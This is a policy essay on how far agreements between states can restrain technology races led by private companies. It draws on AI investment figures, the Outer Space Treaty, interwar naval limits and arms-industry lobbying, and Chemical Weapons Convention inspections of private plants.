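# Can Agreements Between States Restrain Technology Races Driven by Private Firms?

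## How a treaty between governments reaches a private company

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. In arms control treaties, which deal with competition in weapons, governments promise one another to limit the research, production, deployment or use of some technology. Companies are not parties to these treaties and have no direct obligations under them. This mattered little when governments were the only customers, because a treaty could affect companies through state procurement, meaning government purchase of a technology. A government that promised to build fewer battleships could cancel its orders, as the naval powers did in the 1920s, and the shipyards stopped work.

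When private companies' own investment sets the pace of a technology race, a government that wants to slow it cannot do so by canceling its own orders. Artificial intelligence is the leading current example, though chemical makers, biotechnology firms and refrigerant producers posed similar problems earlier. How far can an agreement between states restrain such companies, and how much of the restraint must come from domestic regulation?

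### Who pays for AI

Five American companies plan capital spending of as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (the parent of Google) at most $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta at most $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at most $88 billion. Most of the money goes into data centres and their specialised chips, though some of it serves other business. The four companies other than SpaceX spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts their total for the whole of 2026 above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years before.

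Government budgets for AI are much smaller. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) asks for $58.5 billion for AI and the command networks that use it. Of that, $46 billion would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers over several years, but this part depends on a separate budget bill. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that handles defence spending, said in November 2026 that Congress had run out of time for such a bill. The administration had asked for $350 billion in one-time defence funding. The Senate's own defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of those requests into the regular budget, including money for missile defence and the F-35 fighter, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*. Civilian and military agencies together requested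 $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) says this research is meant to complement industry spending.

If a treaty led Washington to cancel the entire $58.5 billion, the cut would equal about 7 per cent of what the five companies plan to spend in one year, or about 1.5 per cent if the AI Arsenal is excluded. The Pentagon does buy the latest commercial models from the leading American laboratories, which it gives its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil, but the laboratories already make these models for everyone else.

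Investors and suppliers have more power over the pace. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that four of the five companies, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and some are looking to borrow or raise the difference. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion that autumn because outside firms delivered capacity late.

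Nuclear weapons are the usual model for AI treaties, but the comparison is weakest on the role of private companies. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty based partly on nuclear agreements but concedes that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, while large companies build AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and noted that critics cite the role of non-state developers among the analogy's main defects. Hatz responds that a mismatch can be useful because it shows which nuclear arrangements would fail if governments copied them.

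### What drives an arms race

Political scientists have long disputed why arms races happen. One school holds that states, with no authority above them, arm because their rivals do, and that each new weapon on one side brings a countermeasure on the other. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson expressed this as an equation in which a state's arms grow at the rate *ky − ax + g*. Here *y* is the rival's stock of arms, *x* is the state's own, *k* measures how strongly the state reacts, *a* measures how much cost slows the build-up, and *g* stands for whatever pushes the state to arm regardless of the rival. The other school emphasizes domestic forces, which would be part of *g*. The textbook *The Arms Race* names the weapons industry and the military establishment, which seldom thinks it has enough weapons. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* distinguishes cases by whether a build-up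 is the best way for a state to secure itself. If it is, the state is responding sensibly to its surroundings; if not, the explanation is probably domestic. Where reaction to a rival drives the race, a mutual cap addresses the cause, because each side's cut lowers the other's reason to build, and the main difficulty is verifying the cuts. Where domestic forces drive it, restraint also needs domestic rules, because a cap leaves the pressure to build in place and the same interests will try to weaken the treaty or move the money into whatever it doesn't cover.

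In a race driven by private firms, the competitors are often companies in the same country. Google, for example, responds to Microsoft as well as to Chinese developers. A treaty between the United States and China could remove the pressure from foreign rivals but leave the domestic competition unchanged. Because these companies develop the technology, the government would also rely on them for much of its expertise in negotiations, even though they have an interest in continuing the race.

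### From treaty text to penalty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is an example of how an agreement between states reaches a firm. Its Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a "non-governmental entity" carries them out. Private activity "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, but the article places no duty on the company itself.

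Before that sentence could affect a rocket firm, governments first had to sign and ratify the treaty. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. Under Article XIV, the treaty took effect only once five states had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Each country ratifies according to its own constitution. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent, so 34 of the 100 senators can block ratification.

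A treaty reaches a private company through national law. A state that has ratified the treaty, called a state party, needs an implementing law, which is a national statute that turns the treaty's obligations into duties for people and companies on its territory. Without this law, officials in many legal systems have no power to refuse a private space launch or to fine a company that launches anyway. The statute also assigns an agency to administer it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses private launches; under other treaties, a national authority collects company declarations and escorts foreign inspectors. If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can suspend its licence, and a court can impose a fine or, for some offences, a prison sentence.

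A firm can therefore act lawfully at home while its government is in breach of a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) obliges parties to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and bars a state from invoking "the provisions of its internal law" to justify a failure to do so (Article 27). A government cannot excuse a breach by saying that its parliament never passed the necessary statute or that its courts sided with the company. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty plainly broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. Because these rules bind only states, another government can protest, claim compensation or retaliate, but it cannot fine the firm.

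Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is liable for damage that an object launched from its territory does to another state or to that state's citizens and companies, even if the launch is private. This gives governments an added financial incentive to check a rocket and require insurance before they grant a licence.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre surveyed past agreements and concluded that legal status has little effect on whether arms control succeeds. They give the main role to reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Regulating companies in peacetime is different from fighting a war, but a government will probably police its own companies only as long as it believes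 other governments are policing theirs. It can observe how diligently a foreign regulator enforces the rules far less easily than it can observe a foreign fleet.

Companies can also influence how a treaty applies to them by lobbying over the law that implements it, without changing the treaty's text. The Outer Space Treaty, whose text has not changed since 1967, requires authorisation in Article VI but sets no terms for it. Article II forbids states to appropriate the moon or other celestial bodies but does not mention minerals that a company extracts from them. American firms lobbied for a law on space mining, and Congress legalised it in 2015. Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* lists Luxembourg, Japan, China, India and Russia among the countries that later passed similar laws.

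### Five means of leverage

Governments that want a treaty to change what companies do have five main tools.

| Means | What governments promise one another | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Required national law | To forbid or license an activity at home and punish violations | A permit requirement backed by fines or prosecution |
| Inspection | To open sites, private ones included, to outside inspectors | Declarations, visits and some risk to trade secrets |
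| Control of inputs | To license or withhold materials and equipment that the technology needs | A supplier that cannot sell without a permit |
| Access to markets | To restrict trade with states outside the treaty | Lost customers if its home state stays out |
| Payment | To fund compliance, compensation or substitutes | Money for changing or giving up a product |

Most of the other mechanisms depend on national laws that the treaty requires, since inspectors need a legal right of entry and customs officers need a list of what to stop. Governments enforce such laws unevenly. Scher's proposal for AI shows how much a treaty can rely on them. Governments would order owners of more than a small number of advanced chips to report them. Scher expects this to work largely because such chips are expensive, companies own most of them, and companies mostly obey the law or employ someone who will report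 violations.

Inspection has worked at private sites, especially chemical plants. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, point out that the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival might exploit. At private sites, commercial secrets also need protection. Inspection is less reliable for software, because a developer can install a forbidden version after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspection a weak tool for AI unless monitoring is continuous or the limit is built into the hardware.

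They are more hopeful about controlling inputs. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier AI developer (one building the most capable general-purpose models) needs thousands of them working together, so a control can work even if some chips get through. Hatz found several proposals that treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear controls focus on. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processor components, but explicitly warns that the figure is speculative. However, chip controls become less effective over time. Anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model can skip the training and run it with far less compute, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. On one image-recognition benchmark cited by Lamberth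 and Scharre, that requirement halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

The effect of restricting market access depends on which countries have joined the treaty. If the members include most of a company's customers, its government loses a lot by staying out, and the company will advocate joining. If the largest markets are outside, the restrictions mainly hurt the members' own exporters. Paying companies to comply suits a product that is a small part of a firm's business and has a substitute. For AI, the sums look prohibitive. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the five companies' capital spending is approaching the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence each year, and full compensation would also have to cover lost profits.

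### What changes when the developer is a company

Lobbying is the most obvious added difficulty, and it grows with the money at stake. Scher compares the CFC market, worth around $10 billion, with the chip designer Nvidia, whose stock-market value was $4 trillion as of August 2025. CFCs are the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out by treaty. The CFC figure measures sales, while Nvidia's reflects investors' estimate of all future profits. Scher partly allows for this by putting the real gap at a factor of roughly 30, with wide uncertainty. Even if the gap were a tenth of that, AI companies would have more to defend than the CFC makers did. After a treaty is signed, they can lobby over its ratification and then over the implementing law. Later they can press their government to withdraw, which the Outer Space Treaty, for example, allows on one year's notice.

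Unlike a defence ministry, a company can also relocate. If one state licenses strictly and its neighbour does not, the firm can open a subsidiary across the border. The seriousness of this threat depends on what the firm must take with it. Researchers and software are easy to move, but a large data centre is not, because it needs so much electricity. Scher estimates that a single advanced chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them needs the electricity supply of a sizeable town.

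The size of large data centres also limits secrecy. Companies guard their methods from competitors and would guard them from inspectors, but they tend to announce their biggest data centres because investors and local politicians like to hear about them. Small sites and research on modest equipment are much harder to find, and Scher considers verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

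Other features of private development favour the regulator. A government has powers over a company on its territory that it lacks over a rival state: it can demand records, refuse a building permit or jail an executive. Companies also need export licences, foreign customers and lenders. Lenders dislike a borrower whose main product might become illegal next year, so a settled rule has some value to companies even when it is strict. Lamberth and Scharre observed that the rising price of training has concentrated the most advanced work in a handful of rich firms, which leaves a regulator with few firms to oversee.

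Competition can lead companies to support a treaty. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, so even a firm that would welcome a slower pace has reason to keep going. A national regulator can remove that disadvantage among domestic firms by holding them all to one rule, but restraining their competitors abroad takes an agreement between governments. A firm that would welcome a slower pace may well oppose a strict national law and support a treaty with the same content. A treaty appeals least to a firm that expects to win the race, since equal restraint would deny it the lead it hopes to gain.

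## Warship limits and private arms makers between the world wars

Between the world wars, private companies such as Vickers in Britain and Bethlehem Steel in the United States built many of the world's warships, guns and shells. But governments ordered nearly all of the warships, so when they agreed to buy fewer battleships, most battleship building stopped for a decade. Over the same years, the League of Nations tried to regulate the arms companies themselves, but it never brought a treaty on them into force.

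### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It chiefly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines a new capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun larger than 8 inches. The treaty listed the ships each power could keep and capped the total tonnage of their eventual replacements.

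| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling on replacement tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building". They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for war, for example by removing the guns, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, no power could begin a new capital ship until November 1931, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

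Governments carried out these promises by cancelling contracts with private yards. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers from private yards in October 1921. It suspended the orders within a week of the conference's opening and cancelled them after signing the treaty. In New Jersey, the New York Shipbuilding yard had already launched the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete when the US Navy stopped the work and was sunk as a target in 1924. Cancelling an order was enough to stop construction because the yard had no other customer for an unfinished battleship.

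Governments' desire to save money also helped. In the British parliamentary debate of 7 July 1922 (Hansard, 1922), Captain Walter Elliot doubted that Britain had ever intended to build the great ships it had voted for. He thought the savings made at Washington were more economic than humanitarian.

### Licences for private yards

Cancelling orders did not stop a private yard from building an oversized battleship for a country outside the treaty. The treaty therefore banned the construction of capital ships above 35,000 tons "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a member. Article XV applied the limits on size and guns to warships built in member states for outside states. Under Article XVI, a government had to tell the other members when a yard signed such a contract and when it laid the keel, and give the ship's main dimensions. Article XVII barred a member at war from taking over a foreign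 warship under construction in its yards, as Britain had done with two Turkish battleships in 1914. Members also promised not to sell or give their own warships to foreign navies.

Britain needed a law to keep these promises. The minister who introduced it told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the government could limit its own fleet by administrative action but had no power to stop a private firm from building any ship it liked. The Treaties of Washington Act required an Admiralty licence to build, arm or deliver a warship. Its first clause, printed in Hansard (1922) for 10 July, obliged applicants to submit any designs the Admiralty wanted and allowed officials with a warrant to search shipyards. The Admiralty could refuse a licence only where the treaty made this necessary. An offender risked a fine of up to £100, two years in prison and, far more costly, forfeiture of the ship.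 Directors and managers who knew of the offence were also liable.

The firms seem to have accepted this quietly. Colonel Josiah Wedgwood, an MP and warship designer, said in the July debate that the big arms companies would have fought such a bill ten or fifteen years earlier and accused the Admiralty of passing one manufacturer's secrets to another. Wedgwood wanted to go further and let League experts inspect the yards, so that foreigners as well as the British could trust the results, but the treaty provided for no inspection.

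One likely reason for the calm is that little foreign business was at stake. In July 1923, British private yards had only one foreign warship order, a coastal motor boat for Siam (Hansard, 1923). Article XV was therefore little tested in its first years. Elliot had pointed out that German engineers could get round it by setting up a dockyard in Spain, which had not signed, and building giant warships there for a South American navy.

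The act also went no further than the treaty. Joseph Kenworthy, another MP, proposed an amendment to extend the licences to naval equipment and complained that the bill left makers of artillery and poison gas alone. The chairman ruled the amendment out of order because the treaty did not cover equipment.

Other members relied less consistently on licensing. According to government replies in the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933), Japan passed a law in 1924 that put all building and repair of naval vessels under official control, while the United States required no federal permit to manufacture arms. More than a decade after the Washington treaty, then, the US government still controlled private yards mainly as their customer.

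### Cruisers and the Shearer affair

The treaty capped each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, but did not cap the number of cruisers. That December, Leo Amery, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, confirmed in Hansard (1922) that the treaty did not restrict cruiser building. The naval powers then began to compete in building cruisers. In June 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships, but the conference broke up in August without agreement.

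Two years later an American lobbyist, William B. Shearer, sued three shipbuilding companies for $257,655 in unpaid fees. The defendants were Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, which owned New York Shipbuilding. All three had lost battleship contracts because of the Washington treaty. According to Time's *Arson*, Shearer said the companies had already paid him $25,000 and that he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the Geneva conference.

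Time's *Epic Lobby* reported that the Senate passed a resolution by Senator William Borah ordering an inquiry, and that its naval committee summoned four shipbuilders. The newspaper report *Big Navies* said the president of New York Shipbuilding testified that the three firms had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. According to *Big Navy Propaganda*, Bethlehem's chairman, Charles Schwab, called the hiring "most unwise" and blamed a vice-president. Bethlehem Steel wrote to President Herbert Hoover that, as far as its leaders could recall, they had not known of Shearer until December 1927, months after the conference.

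Shearer certainly tried to disrupt the Geneva negotiations. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* describes how he spent six weeks there stirring up disputes over statistics and keeping the British and American positions on cruiser tonnage apart. Viscount Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation, accused Shearer of deliberately misrepresenting a statement that Britain did not dispute the American claim to an equal navy. In a letter quoted in *Against Britain*, Bridgeman wrote that Shearer intended to stir up ill-feeling.

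But Shearer claimed to have wrecked the conference when he was suing for a larger fee. According to *Naval Propagandist*, he later told the senators that no American delegate had wanted it to fail, and he no longer claimed to have broken it up. The British and American navies also had a real disagreement over cruisers. Britain said it needed about 70, many of them small, to guard its sea routes. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted larger cruisers with 8-inch guns, under a total tonnage limit too low for the number Britain wanted. France and Italy had declined to take part, for reasons unrelated to American shipyards.

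The London naval conference of 1930 also suggests that the lobbying was secondary. The same three powers agreed on cruiser limits there, largely because a new British government had reduced its requirement from 70 to 50 cruisers. The shipbuilders had as much to lose as in 1927, but the scandal may have made them more cautious, which weakens the comparison. The hearings ended on 11 January, ten days before the conference opened, according to the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930). Britain then extended its licences for private yards to cover large submarines, as Hansard (1930) records.

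Lobbying may have had more effect in Washington, where Shearer handed out pamphlets supporting a bill for 15 new cruisers. The bill passed. *American Shipbuilders* reports that in March 1929 Shearer wrote to the president of Newport News that a secret British document had influenced the Senate's handling of the bill, but this is again Shearer's own account, written to a client. The shipbuilders' spending suggests that they cared more about other legislation. *Big Navies* reports that they spent $143,000 promoting a 1928 law on merchant shipping, about three times what they paid Shearer.

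The Japanese government, whose navy resented its lower ratio, ended the naval limits by giving notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

### The League and the arms manufacturers

In Article 8 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, members agreed that private manufacture of arms was "open to grave objections" and asked the League's Council to advise how to prevent its "evil effects". The Council also had to consider the needs of members that could not make their own weapons, and this requirement caused trouble for the next fifteen years.

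In 1921 a League commission listed the usual charges against arms firms: that they bribed officials, spread false reports about foreign military programmes, bought influence over newspapers and formed rings that played countries off against one another. Campaigners quoted the list as the League's verdict, but the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, pointed out that the commission had listed arguments on both sides and reached no conclusion (Hansard, 1934). A complaint from Latvia in 1926 carried more weight because Latvia was a customer. Its government told the League that firms had encouraged neighbouring states to compete, sold outdated weapons before offering better ones, and acted together to keep prices high.

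Most of the League's expert commission initially wanted each government to control its own arms manufacturers through national laws based on common principles, according to a report in India Office Records' *File 1355/1917 Pt 5 'Arms Traffic Convention'*. They treated manufacture as a domestic matter and trade as an international one. The League therefore dealt with trade first and, as Hansard (1925) records, postponed a convention on private manufacture until it saw the results.

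Forty-four delegations attended the arms trade conference at Geneva, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). On 17 June 1925 the conference produced a convention under which governments would license arms exports and publish figures on them. The conference also adopted the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. The catalogue of the Mundaneum, a Belgian archive, lists 35 signatories to the trade convention, but few ratified it. By December 1929 France and the Netherlands were the only arms-producing countries to have notified Britain of their ratification, according to Hansard (1929). The convention never entered into force.

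States without arms industries had reason to dislike a treaty that covered only the arms trade. Export figures would reveal what they bought from abroad, while a producing state could arm itself from its own factories without publishing anything. To remove this inequality, a treaty also had to cover manufacture. The League appointed a special commission in December 1926, but its members could not agree on a single text in 1928 (Hansard, 1928). The next year they produced a draft convention that combined control of private manufacture with publicity for arms production in general (League of Nations, *Rapport au Conseil*, 1929).

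The Disarmament Conference, which opened at Geneva in 1932, then took up the question. Denmark, France, Poland and Spain proposed to abolish private arms manufacture. According to the League of Nations report of 1933, they argued that firms seeking a return on capital need a growing demand for arms, and that demand grows when international relations are tense. They added that such firms would press their governments to let them supply countries at war, by arguing that foreign competitors would do so anyway. The Spectator (1934) similarly argued that governments hesitated to embargo arms to warring states because doing so would penalise important interests at home.

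Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States opposed abolishing private arms manufacture. They held that national law could deal with bribery and improper influence, and export rules with sales to the wrong buyers. Many of their suppliers mainly made civilian goods and could switch to weapons when a government needed them. Without these firms, states would have to build or buy factories at great expense and keep them running between orders.

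Countries that imported their weapons also worried about the law of neutrality. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a neutral government could not supply arms to a country at war, though private firms in its territory could. If every arms factory belonged to a state, a small country under attack might find no lawful neutral seller. To guard against this, it would have to stockpile weapons in peacetime or build its own factories, and both would spread armaments. Supporters of abolishing private manufacture replied that private firms already exported only with their governments' consent, so importers gained little from private ownership. Persia was willing to abolish private manufacture only if state factories also came under international control. Turkey proposed to put all arms factories under international ownership and divide production so that no country could make a complete range of weapons.

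The committee could not settle the questions of abolition and international ownership and referred both to the full conference. A later League of Nations draft applied the same rules to state and private factories, which partly addressed the importers' complaint. The committee approved draft articles in April 1935, but the conference never adopted a treaty. In September 1937 the League's Assembly instead recommended that each government consider its own "internal measures".

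### National controls in the 1930s

A US Senate committee chaired by Gerald Nye investigated the arms industry from 1934 to 1936. It found no record of any munitions company supporting arms limitation, but a good deal of evidence that some had opposed it. For instance, after Peru and Chile peacefully settled a border dispute, a vice-president of Electric Boat, which sold submarines to Peru, complained to a counterpart at Vickers-Armstrong that the State Department had slowed Peruvian orders. The letter shows that the settlement went against the firm's interests and that the firm had failed to prevent it.

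Congress introduced federal controls on 31 August 1935. The version in force from 1937, reprinted in the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), required arms manufacturers and traders to register with the secretary of state and keep records open to inspection. Every import or export of arms needed a licence, and federal agencies could not buy arms from an unregistered firm. When the president proclaimed that foreign states were at war, existing licences to supply them lapsed. Although no treaty in force obliged the US government to use these powers, it told the League that the law would let it comply with practically all of the 1925 convention.

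Britain appointed a Royal Commission in 1935 under Sir John Eldon Bankes, a retired judge. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) recounts that witnesses against the arms companies accused them of creating war scares to sell weapons. The commission called the charges against British firms few and the evidence "scanty". It advised against a state monopoly, mainly because private factories gave the country spare capacity for war. But it wanted a minister to take full responsibility for the industry, profits to be limited, and export licences to be granted only for sales that were positively desirable.

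The government rejected the new ministry and the stricter test for exports in May 1937, when Britain was rearming. It argued that foreign competitors would take the lost orders, and that exports kept factories ready for war. It accepted specific licences for military aircraft but refused to impose them on civil aircraft while other countries had no similar rule. It also declined to require proof of import authorisation from the buyer's government until other supplying countries accepted the same requirement by treaty. The lack of an international agreement directly weakened Britain's domestic rules.

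France went furthest, passing a law to nationalise its arms industry. Trade unions had made nationalisation a condition of supporting Léon Blum's new government, according to the Dominion's *Demand by Unions* (1936). The Auckland Star's *State Control* (1936) reported that the Chamber of Deputies passed the bill by 484 votes to 85. It became law on 11 August 1936. Édouard Daladier, the defence minister, urged other countries that wanted peace to follow France's example, according to the Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936).

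In the 1938 League of Nations document, the French government described how the law worked. By March 1937 the war and navy departments had expropriated twelve factories or groups of workshops, including some that belonged to Schneider, Renault and Hotchkiss. Owners received the value of what they lost, with no allowance for profit. The air ministry expropriated assets from seventeen firms and placed them in six aircraft companies in which the state held most of the shares. Arms makers that remained private needed a five-year licence, which the state could cancel if they broke the rules.

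Nationalisation gave the French government much closer control over production and profits, but the law did not require France to make fewer weapons. The government used its new powers partly to prepare industry for mobilisation and to encourage military research. Public ownership did not remove the incentive to export either. The British commission had warned that under a state monopoly the profit might go to the taxpayer, but "the inducement would remain". France's new aircraft companies sold abroad through their own sales agency, the French Office for Air Equipment Exports.

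## The Chemical Weapons Convention and inspections of private chemical plants

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but let governments make and store them. Even so, American companies that had produced poison gas in the First World War lobbied the Senate against it, and the United States ratified it only in 1975, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress. By then the industry was changing its mind, and it later helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Under the convention, international inspectors visit private factories to check that nobody is making these weapons.

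The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to run the inspections. Eight states declared stockpiles, and inspectors verified the destruction of the last of these in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025). Governments owned these weapons and had paid for them, whereas chemical companies had built their plants with their own money to supply pesticides, medicines and plastics.

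### Why the ban reached civilian factories

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, arms control treaties had rarely covered private factories. One exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let Soviet inspectors into two contractor-run plants in Maryland and Utah, but those plants made missiles and launchers. A chemical weapons treaty had to cover a much wider range of plants because ordinary commercial equipment can produce the weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, which a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. Satellites are little help in detecting such production, and the United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants.

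A ban on every chemical with a military use would have closed much of the industry, so the negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as farming, medicine or manufacturing, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that use. The definition also covers poisons that are not yet on any list. Five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with the frog toxin epibatidine. In March 2026, after they reached that conclusion, the OPCW's Director-General confirmed in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any use of a toxic chemical to kill falls under the ban.

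Under this definition, a company can lawfully make thousands of tonnes of a dangerous ingredient, so other governments want some assurance about where it goes. Article VI of the convention therefore requires each state party to declare the relevant plants on its territory every year and open them to inspection.

Britain implements the convention through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which requires companies, universities and individuals that work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information and admit inspectors. The British national authority, an office in the energy ministry, collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It then files one set of declarations for the whole country. Many governments are slow to file theirs. OPCW's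 *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 76 states met the deadline for their 2024 declarations and another 25 filed late, and that 72 met the deadline for 2025.

### Schedules and thresholds

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how directly they can be used as weapons and how much commercial use they have. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents and their final ingredients, which have almost no civilian market. Schedule 2 contains ingredients with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, including phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

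Inspectors can also visit "other chemical production facilities", the convention's term for plants that make nothing on the three lists. These plants produce large amounts of discrete organic chemicals, a category that includes nearly all carbon compounds, and some could switch their equipment to making weapons agents. The threshold for declaring a plant is lower if its product contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main quantities and time limits.

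| Category | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | Any declared facility | 24 hours | Set for each site by agreement |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
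| Other facilities | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

For Schedule 2, the rules cover companies that make, process or consume the chemicals. For Schedule 3 and the other facilities, inspections apply only to producers, so a soap maker that buys its ingredients is not inspected. Plants that only make explosives, hydrocarbons or plastics are exempt, as are oil refineries and breweries.

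These limits kept the burden on most companies small. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, estimated in 1997 testimony that about 2,000 American sites would have to file declarations (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). More than 90 per cent of the sites made only unlisted organic chemicals. Their owners would fill in a three-page form giving the plant's location and a broad range for its output, but would not have to name their products.

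### A routine inspection

A routine inspection involves no accusation. The OPCW considers risk when choosing Schedule 2 sites and selects Schedule 3 and other facilities at random, though it is less likely to choose some sites it has already visited. It notifies the government, whose national authority alerts the company, meets the inspectors on arrival and escorts them to the plant.

Under the convention's Verification Annex, managers first spend up to three hours briefing the inspectors on the site's layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They must confirm that the declaration is accurate and that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

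Inspectors sometimes take samples and run them through a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, linked instruments that separate a mixture and identify its compounds. To protect trade secrets, the software checks the results only against a library of relevant chemicals. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the government's representatives and the plant's staff. It has ten days to write a final report, which the OPCW keeps confidential. The report, with any comments from the government, goes to the director-general within 30 days of the visit.

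Inspections are modest in scale. According to OPCW figures, an average inspection in 2024 took about eight inspector-days at an "other" facility and about 18 at a Schedule 2 site. Schedule 2 sites normally have a facility agreement, in which the government and the OPCW settle in advance which areas and records inspectors may see. Reinsch promised American companies that they would help prepare these agreements.

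Managed access protects secrets that an agreement has not covered. A plant may shroud equipment, lock away papers, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. It must then offer them another way to check compliance. For instance, a company could cover the temperature gauge on a reactor but let inspectors test the product for ingredients of nerve agents. Governments can use managed access during routine visits to "other" facilities and during challenge inspections.

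A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another state party and can take place anywhere, including at an undeclared site. The accusing government does not have to name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member governments, can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote.

### How the industry came to support the treaty

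The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, began to support a ban in 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, its members no longer made chemical weapons and had no sales to protect. They had also seen the public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War, and knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad. Since a treaty might come anyway, they preferred to help write it. In October 1987 the association's board formally committed the industry to working for the treaty. It also set up a group of senior executives, drawn from ten large companies, that met regularly with American officials.

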